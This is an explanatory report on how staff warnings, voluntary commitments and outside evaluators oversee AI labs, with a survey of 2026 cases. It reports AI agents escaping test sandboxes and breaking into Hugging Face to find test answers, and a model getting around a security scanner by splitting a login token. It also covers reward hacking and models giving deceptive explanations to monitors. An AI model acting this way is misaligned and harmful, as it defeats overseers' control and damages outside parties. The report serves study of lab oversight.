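# Staff Warnings, Voluntary Commitments and Dependent Auditors as Oversight of AI Labs

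## What oversight of a training run requires

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies, often called labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A training run, which shapes a model's behaviour with data and rewards, can last weeks or months. The lab then goes on testing the model and using it in its own work, often well before the public hears of it. Problems during this period can harm people who have no connection with the company, so it matters who is watching and what they can do.

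Apart from the law, three checks apply to a lab during this work. Its staff can object internally. Its voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that no authority can enforce, record what it said it would do. Many of these are in a safety framework, the lab's document on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it will respond if it finds them. Outside evaluators test its models or examine its safety claims. One of them is METR, a nonprofit that Beth Barnes founded in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, in part because she felt that a neutral third party should be developing such tests, TIME reported in 2024.

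### From pretraining to release

Work on a model begins with pretraining, in which the lab trains a very large neural network to predict the next word across a vast body of text. The model only produces text at this stage, so its conduct gives employees little to worry about. A worried employee is more likely to notice that the model is improving faster than the lab had planned for, or that security is too weak to protect such a valuable model from theft. The main number to watch is perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts text but is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI has proposed it as a basis for shared limits on capability, but according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by TechCrunch, the company's chief scientist concedes that labs' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses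 gains from step-by-step reasoning. Management decides whether to hold back a project of this size. Anthropic's management delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks in 2026, a decision the company said was independent of any safety incident.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the lab gives the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Many tasks now call for an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The lab runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep its actions from affecting the outside world. Overseers can monitor the model's behavior at this stage. The usual problem is reward hacking, in which the model earns its score in a way the trainers didn't intend, for instance by finding the answer file instead of solving the problem.

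An employee who reads the logs might see a few such cases and dismiss them, or might notice that they are becoming more frequent. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reviewed a past run that contributed to one of its research models. It found that agents searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools more often as training went on, and that training then reinforced this behavior. OpenAI used monitors that it had improved with hindsight, so the increase may not have been clear to anyone at the time.

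OpenAI, at least, has recently changed who can stop a run at this stage. Its automated monitoring used to miss some of the runs in which models used tools. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a top-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the Chinese outlet IT之家 later described a central control that cuts off a workload's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It also reported that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days after one of them got past its network restrictions on 20 September. A week after that episode, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they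 continue any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. OpenAI can still change its own rules for stopping a run.

Internal testing overlaps with training. Staff run evaluations to measure, for example, how well a model can hack, and they often switch off some safeguards to find the limit of its abilities. An employee might notice a score that crosses a threshold in the safety framework, or a model acting outside the bounds of its test. They might also see safety teams pressured to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date, a problem that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point to in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

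The people running a test can halt it, but people higher up decide whether the lab goes ahead with the model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. A model that reaches the framework's "High" level of capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a summary of the frameworks then in force, lists the counterparts at Anthropic (the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, for high-risk cases) and Google (a set of internal councils), which are also part of their companies' own governance.

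The lab then deploys the model internally, using it in its own work. The model may read company code, run experiments and handle systems that the lab would never open to a customer. Employees are its only users, so only they can notice it doing something nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case, in which a model that could work alone for long periods misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, used what it had seen to build new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access.

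Release is the last stage, and a model may not reach it. Management can still hold the model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before public release. At release, the lab publishes a system card, which reports on the model's tests and safeguards. An employee who knows the internal results can compare them with the card. Customers, academics and journalists can try the model for themselves only after release.

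### Why a check before release comes too late

Most outside testing has taken place just before release, as it does for ordinary consumer products. A carmaker crash-tests a car before selling it, and that works because the danger falls mainly on whoever buys and drives it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, explains why this approach suits powerful AI badly. Someone may steal the model from the lab's computers, employees may secretly misuse it, or the model itself may pursue goals its makers did not intend, either during training or once they are using it internally. A test just before release does little against theft and nothing about harm that has already happened inside the company. METR prefers the comparison with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where precautions start long before deployment.

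Training is also harder to undo than deployment. A lab can end the risk from customers by withdrawing a model, but if it stops a training run, it still has the trained model, which someone can steal.

METR does pre-release testing itself and calls it probably necessary, since it can prevent abuse by outside users. Brundage and colleagues provide evidence for this view, noting that British and American government testers found problems before release, which developers then fixed. But METR disputes that such testing is enough.

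Weeks or months can also pass between training and release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) estimates that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model for at least six weeks, from 24 February 2026, before announcing it on 7 April. The paper adds that a lab may never release some models, so they would never receive the outside scrutiny that comes with a launch.

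*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that governance of the practice appeared to be absent. Two laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, now require developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use and to report on those risks periodically, but Delaney and colleagues observe that neither law sets a minimum standard for these plans. Coverage is still incomplete; for example, the risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally but only "in some cases" to internal ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) still describes policymakers and the public as poorly placed to measure the risk because they cannot see what is going on.

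Moving the test earlier does not solve the problem by itself. A lab keeps changing the model and the software around it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. OpenAI defends limited internal use by arguing that no fixed set of tests will reveal everything a model might do, and its own experience supports this. Some failures will therefore appear first in the lab's own systems or in whatever they connect to, so whoever oversees internal use has to watch while the work goes on.

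### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 such a failure affected another company. While OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, agents under test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI had trained over May and June did most of this. OpenAI (2026) said in an update added to its first disclosure on 28 July that it had never meant to release the model.

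Staff at OpenAI saw signs of trouble as early as late May. The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained the activity and disclosed it on 16 July, without yet knowing whose agents were responsible. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its investigators to the agents, and the next day they linked the agents to the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the damage described in the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how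 its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published an outside analysis the same day, and that OpenAI had limited its scope to the events of 7 to 13 July.

A check tied to release would not have covered this model, because there was no release. OpenAI had not applied the protections it builds for customers to these tests, nor was it running its monitors for reading a model's reasoning on them. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company was judging its own improved system after it knew what to look for, but its estimate suggests that someone with the right information could have acted in time. Axios notes that in the weeks that followed, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing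 before deployment.

### Four tests for any check on a lab

The incident helps to show what a check on a lab must be able to do. Four questions cover most of it.

- **Can it see what matters?** The evidence in July lay in agents' logs and security alerts, and no system card would have carried it.
- **Can it judge independently?** Independence here means the freedom to report a damaging finding without losing money, access or standing.
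- **Can it tell people outside?** Hugging Face had an obvious interest in knowing what OpenAI's agents could do, and so do regulators and the public.
- **Can it change what the company does?** Someone has to be able to stop a run, or to make carrying on costly enough that management stops it.

Staff see the most of a training run, but the lab pays them and may bind them to secrecy, and most of them can only ask someone senior to stop it. A voluntary commitment gives other people a standard to judge the lab by, but by itself it provides no information about the run. The lab judges its own compliance, and no authority can make it comply. Evaluators work outside the company, but they see only what the lab agrees to show them. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of work that relies on non-public information. Evaluators can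 advise a pause but cannot order one.

No single check has to pass all four tests. An engineer who has seen the logs and an evaluator who is free to publish could make up for each other's weaknesses if the lab lets them talk, so much depends on the terms under which each works.

### Evaluations and audits

Evaluations and audits justify different degrees of reassurance, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. They define an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party, which gathers evidence to assure others that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. Unlike an evaluation, which can simply report a measurement, an audit must reach a verdict, so it needs a statement or standard to check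 the company against.

METR's list of publications for October 2026 includes a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities. That exercise was an evaluation of how well the monitor resists people who are trying to fool it. An auditor would check whether OpenAI followed its rule on pausing within 30 minutes. The auditor would ask for the record of every top-priority alert and check whether the teams paused the activity each time they could not rule out a real problem. The monitor could do well in the evaluation while the company failed the audit, or vice versa.

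Sources disagree about how strict the standard must be. For Brundage and colleagues, an audit can verify the company's own claims, so a lab's safety framework could serve as the standard. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires more of what it calls a criterion audit. The criteria must be standardised and public, and the auditor must have no conflict of interest with the client. This stricter version guards against a lab passing an audit by meeting an easy standard it set for itself, but it is harder to apply in a field with few settled standards.

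Much of what is called auditing in AI is neither based on an established standard nor independent. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the documents it covered referred to an established standard or certification, and over half did not specify who the auditor was. Most of the people involved were neither external nor independent.

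## Reported cases of staff warnings and how managers responded

Outside auditing of AI labs is still undeveloped, so much of what the public knows about their internal decisions comes from employees who talk to reporters, sign letters or resign. The companies also give their own accounts, mostly when they have paused something. A lab may slow down because of staff concerns, a test result, or an incident that outsiders already know about. These causes often overlap, and the evidence rarely points to just one.

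### The monitoring emails at OpenAI

Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security protocols in response. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported this in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 29 September 2026).

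The full article, which the Indian news site DT Next carried, describes this as part of a pattern. Staff had been raising concerns about model testing for months, and had also asked about vulnerabilities in the software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. Two employees said managers brushed these questions aside or acted on them too slowly, so managers apparently did act on some of them. Staff also said that President Greg Brockman and Chief Information Security Officer Dane Stuckey made many of the daily security decisions, and that Chief Executive Sam Altman was not closely involved.

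OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes security reports seriously and has internal channels for raising safety issues. He said it had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but acknowledged "a need to move faster". He did not deny the exchange in his reply as the Times reported it.

The reporters saw the messages, so the account of the warnings doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The claim that nothing changed is less certain, because it rests on the word of the employees, who may not have known what other teams were doing. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses. But outsiders who gave their names described a similar reception. Researchers at the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI in July how they had broken into its systems, and Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such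 lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, said his team's report of a serious flaw languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly.

OpenAI might not have prevented the July attack even if it had heeded its employees' warnings. The employees had found the right weakness, judging by OpenAI's own estimate of what better monitoring would have caught. But the executives were defending a release schedule, and a research model that OpenAI says it never meant to release did most of the hacking, so the emails may have been about other models. The article does not say whether the monitoring that the employees wanted would have covered the hacking tests.

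The case still shows that staff saw the problem early and told people who had the power to fix it. According to the employees, those people put the launch date first.

### The Axios report on unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported much wider unease at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control over it was growing dangerously fast.

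Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports two technical worries behind the staff warnings. One is reward hacking, which can lead advanced models to get around their guardrails. The other is that models increasingly conceal their reasoning, and that the most advanced ones give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that, in some tests, sources found the systems difficult and at times impossible to control.

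Staff disagree about what to do. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some believe the labs can fix these problems, while others want them to stop training new models altogether. They have also discussed keeping future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, as METR had also argued, and that the company might hold back releases even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

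Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. IBTimes UK notes that Axios did not name these employees or report any answer from executives to that particular charge. Democratic politicians took up the story at once. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly.

The Axios report is good evidence that serious worry exists at both companies. Its sources are anonymous, but a reporter who knows who they are can check that they had access to the discussions they describe, and more than two dozen people are too many to dismiss as one team with a grievance. The report cannot show how common the worry is among thousands of employees, because people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a journalist. The number of sources is also weaker evidence if several of them heard the same thing at the same meeting.

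The claim that models deceive their monitors is harder to support with employees' reports. An employee can truthfully report seeing a misleading explanation, but other researchers would need the transcripts to judge whether the model was concealing something or had only explained itself poorly.

A lab may also keep a model unreleased for reasons unrelated to danger. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) described an Anthropic model known only as Model 2, which staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

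### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon voiced similar fears under his own name and gave up unvested Anthropic shares to do it. He was a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. He left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months, and told Axios that staff there have to stay for six months before their shares vest. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that his post on X drew more than 125 million views.

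In it he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and gambling with people's lives. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had but felt compelled to race in case someone less careful got there first. He wanted American labs to agree on a slower pace, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

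Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried about what it might do as the pressure increased. His case is therefore not evidence that the company broke its own rules. He also did not point to a particular warning that a manager had rejected, so his case is better evidence of how people at the labs see the risk than of how managers handle complaints.

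Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Another colleague, Sam Marks, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). If Marks is right, a junior employee who raises a concern may find that their manager already shares it but feels unable to act on it.

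In a New York Times article that The Irish Times reprinted, six people said that AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold a company to its safety commitments. She asked workers who stayed in their jobs to think about how they could use their leverage.

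Executives agreed with much of this in principle. Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons were the growing use of AI to build its own successors and the Hugging Face incident. He may well have been working on the essay before Coxon resigned, so the timing doesn't show that the resignation prompted it, and it's hard to know how much weight he gave to his own staff.

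Both companies had reasons to avoid acting alone, since they were planning to sell shares to the public and Chinese competitors were close behind. They also feared that an agreement between them to slow down could break antitrust law. So they offered their staff a slowdown that others would join. In November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, although by then Anthropic had delayed a training run on its own.

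### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees had already made a more cautious appeal that summer. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,000 people who worked at frontier AI companies published a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Pacing the Frontier (2026) website listed 1,171 signatories, and in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 a day after the statement was published.

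The headline of Gold's (2026) CNN report on the letter, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, goes further than the letter did. As thezvi stresses, the signatories asked for preparations that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. People with quite different views of the danger could sign it, so the large number of names is good evidence that staff want the option of slowing down, but weak evidence that they want to use it now.

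Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the letter's signatories, so staff were not confronting management. An employee risks little by signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply to CNN.

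In those replies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised to change its own training plans. Altman said in an interview the same day that the industry might have to pace development, but he was talking about the questions raised by OpenAI's escaped models. One signatory, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, added that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

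### Earlier warnings

Similar complaints go back at least to 2024. That May, Jan Leike resigned as joint head of the OpenAI team that worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He wrote that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI broke up the team. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked labs to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. The company said the launch had been stressful but it had not cut corners.

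OpenAI disclosed the next case itself. In April 2025 the company released a model even though some expert testers had said that its behavior felt "off". NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, which carries a CNBC report, quotes OpenAI's later conclusion that this was "the wrong call". Because the company confirmed both the warning and its decision to go ahead, this is one of the best-documented cases. However, the fault was in how the model behaved with customers, which OpenAI may find easier to discuss openly than weak security during training.

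By February 2026 several people had quit or gone public with their fears, and Axios' *AI+* (2026) was treating this as a trend across OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies.

### When labs slowed or stopped work

Managers have also stopped work, sometimes when doing so hurt their company. In the earliest example from 2026, OpenAI paused a model built to work alone for long periods. According to OpenAI, staff saw the model get around restrictions during limited internal use and testing. In one test, they told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. It instead followed conflicting instructions in the benchmark, spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, and posted the results on a public GitHub page. In another test, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token in two and put it back together when needed.

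OpenAI says that incidents like these led it to pause internal use. The pause came before the Hugging Face break-in of 11 to 13 July, because access had been back for several weeks by 20 July. OpenAI therefore acted on what it had observed before any public scandal. It does not say whether an employee or an automated system noticed the behavior first, or whether anyone argued for carrying on. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. It judged what they missed to be minor.

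The reasoning of the model with the login token included an explicit statement that it was trying to get round the scanner. If Axios' sources are right that newer models hide their reasoning, staff may not get such clear evidence in future cases.

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. OpenAI based the decision on its own tests and its voluntary commitment, but a source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also described "real concern internally" among researchers and said the Hugging Face incident had begun a broader shift in thinking at the labs. By then, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, so the next model might not face the same threshold.

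OpenAI's September training pause has a clearer trigger, a model that got past its network restrictions on 20 September. A review then found earlier cases that nobody had detected. Employees had complained about poor monitoring months earlier, and the failure showed they were right, but no account of the pause suggests that OpenAI was acting on their complaints.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that staff can change a decision. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release the model, and DT Next and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* both attribute this to concerns raised by the company's own researchers. KTVU adds that OpenAI spoke of weighing the model's capability against its unauthorized behavior, so the researchers probably had test results to support their concerns. They were also speaking eight days after a serious failure,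 when the company was under intense public scrutiny. Executives had put the schedule first a few months earlier, but this time they gave it up. Outsiders cannot tell whether the same researchers would have prevailed in the spring.

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run is the hardest case to interpret. Amodei announced in his 30 November essay that the company had moved the run from November to January. He said that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company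 is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues.

The announcement came six days after the Axios story, but there is reason to doubt that the leak prompted it. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in a prospectus filed on 26 October, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. The decision therefore came before the Axios report, though quite possibly after the September appeals from staff. Amodei does not say whether those appeals influenced it.

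The post's main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. The blogger still believes Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay is probably real, but outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic lost by it or whether the company would have been ready to start in November anyway.

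### The cases compared

The table compares the cases. Its last column gives the most likely reason for any decision to slow down.

| Case | Stage | Concern and audience | Response | Reason for slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike resigns, May 2024 | Safety research | Tells the public that products come before safety | OpenAI breaks up his team | Did not slow |
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | None in particular | Thirteen current and former staff ask labs to protect people who speak up | No link to a halt in work | Did not slow |
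| GPT-4o testing, reported July 2024 | Before release | Staff tell the press that testing was rushed | OpenAI denies cutting corners | Did not slow |
| OpenAI model with "off" behavior, April 2025 | Before release | Expert testers tell OpenAI | OpenAI releases it, then admits a mistake | Did not slow |
| Monitoring emails, months before July 2026 | Testing | Two staff tell top executives that monitoring is weak | Executives cite the release schedule | Did not slow |
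| Long-horizon model, by early summer 2026 | Internal use | OpenAI sees the model evade its controls | Pause, new safeguards, limited return | Behavior in use and testing |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | None in particular | Over 1,000 staff and executives ask the US government for tools to slow AI | OpenAI and Anthropic welcome it | Did not slow |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Before release | OpenAI cannot rule out "Critical" capability | Slower release | Test results, after a public incident |
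| Coxon resigns, September 2026 | None in particular | Tells the public that labs are racing recklessly | Executives back a joint slowdown | No proven link to a halt in work |
| OpenAI training pause, September 2026 | Training | A model reaches the internet without permission | Training stops for a review | Incident in training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Before release | Researchers raise safety concerns with OpenAI | OpenAI shelves the release | Staff concerns, probably with test results |
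| Anthropic's next model, autumn 2026 | Before pretraining | Anthropic wants better security and alignment | Delay of at least six weeks | Precaution, by its own account |
| Axios report, November 2026 | Training and internal use | Staff fear they cannot control new models | Both labs say releases may slow | No proven link to a halt in work |

Staff warnings alone rarely seem to have stopped anything. Managers were more likely to act when they also had a test result or an incident to respond to, and the one decision that reporters credit to researchers came just after an incident. This fits the idea that a warning needs hard evidence to support it, but the table is not a fair sample of warnings, so any success rate calculated from it would be unreliable.

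### Why ignored warnings are easier to find

Selection bias is a distortion caused by differences between the cases we can see and those we can't. An employee has a motive to leak when a manager ignores a problem, especially if something then goes wrong. If the manager fixes the problem, the employee has little reason to call a reporter, and the reporter would have little to write about.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose staff at a lab raise 100 concerns in a year, and managers resolve 80 and ignore 20. If one in four of the ignored concerns reaches the press, but only one in 80 of the resolved ones does, the public would read about six concerns, five of them ignored, even though managers resolved 80% of the total. Nobody knows the real figures for any lab, so the same stories could come from a lab where managers usually act on concerns or from one where they rarely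 do.

The monitoring emails became an international story because OpenAI's agents later attacked another company. Employees have presumably given other warnings that weren't followed by any harm, some because the employees were mistaken and some because the lab was lucky, and newspapers report few of those. Managers therefore can't use the known cases to estimate how often a worried employee turns out to be right.

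The bias can also work in a lab's favor. Companies choose which of their pauses to describe, and a pause that ends with better safeguards is good publicity. They have less reason to publish a failure that nobody else noticed. For example, Google's Gemini model hacked into three companies in May 2026, but Google disclosed this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal had asked about it, according to KTVU. Until the newspaper inquired, the public had no chance to ask whether employees had raised the alarm at the time and whether they had got a proper response.

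A lab could correct much of this by publishing how many safety concerns its staff raise each year, how many lead to a change and how long that takes. Pusateri pointed to OpenAI's internal channels, but the Times quotes no figures from him on how people use them. Even a full count would miss the concerns that employees keep to themselves. An employee who remembers OpenAI dismissing Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, or the dismissal of three researchers in October 2026, may hesitate to send an email like the ones about monitoring, whatever the reasons for those dismissals.

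## Dismissals, secrecy agreements and protection for staff who speak up

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical point of contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

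All three had pressed OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable. Many current models write out their intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and a lab can search these steps for signs of misconduct. A model designed to do more of its thinking without writing it down might be more capable, but overseers would have less to read. In 2025 the three had helped write a paper, with co-authors from several labs, that urged developers to keep chains of thought readable.

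*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened next. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including these three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, of passing on the information, and asked to see his chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

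The dismissed researchers say the reasons OpenAI gave them were pretexts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

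Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He had shared a proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt, but says he had permission to discuss it and removed company secrets first. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

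On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They deny that they were The Information's source and argue that the article damaged their own efforts to get labs to agree on limits. They describe the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and say that OpenAI was writing its internal policies while the work was under way. They say Korbak tried to follow those policies as they stood at the time.

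OpenAI's answer has been consistent but general. Its first statement said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. On 9 October its research leaders said the company had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and is very forgiving of honest mistakes. The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no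 problem with Wang's email access in itself, which leaves its objection unclear.

Neither side disputes that Korbak had an official role dealing with METR, that staff used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, or that the three had criticised the company's direction. Nobody outside the company has learned what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, who received it, or whether a written rule forbade it at the time. OpenAI says it keeps individual employment matters private. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, since they might equally have cleared the researchers or shown that they were at fault.

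The two accounts are less contradictory than they seem, because a company can accept that an employee's concern is legitimate and still dismiss them for taking restricted information to an outsider. OpenAI's claim that it dismissed no one for raising concerns could be true in the sense it intends, even if Korbak remembers his exit meeting accurately. The important question is whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who broke the same rules for a reason unrelated to safety.

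There is evidence for both sides. OpenAI had tolerated open criticism from these people for some time. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes both posts, which are evidence against the simplest version of the researchers' account, in which the company punishes anyone who speaks up. But after a leak inquiry, OpenAI removed three people in one afternoon, all of them central to its work with outsiders, and Wang's alleged offence seems to have had little to do with the leak.

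Greenblatt's dual role may explain part of the disagreement. He had publicly called for an investigation of the Hugging Face incident and was campaigning for limits on unreadable designs. METR then contracted him to help analyse OpenAI's logs for that investigation. Korbak could have seen a message to him as routine contact, while a security officer could have seen it as an unapproved channel to a campaigner. The Journal reported that the scope of the investigation was already contentious, with Korbak worried that METR would get too little access and Mia Glaese, who leads research and safety, wanting to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

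Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the case on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November, and no public answer is known.

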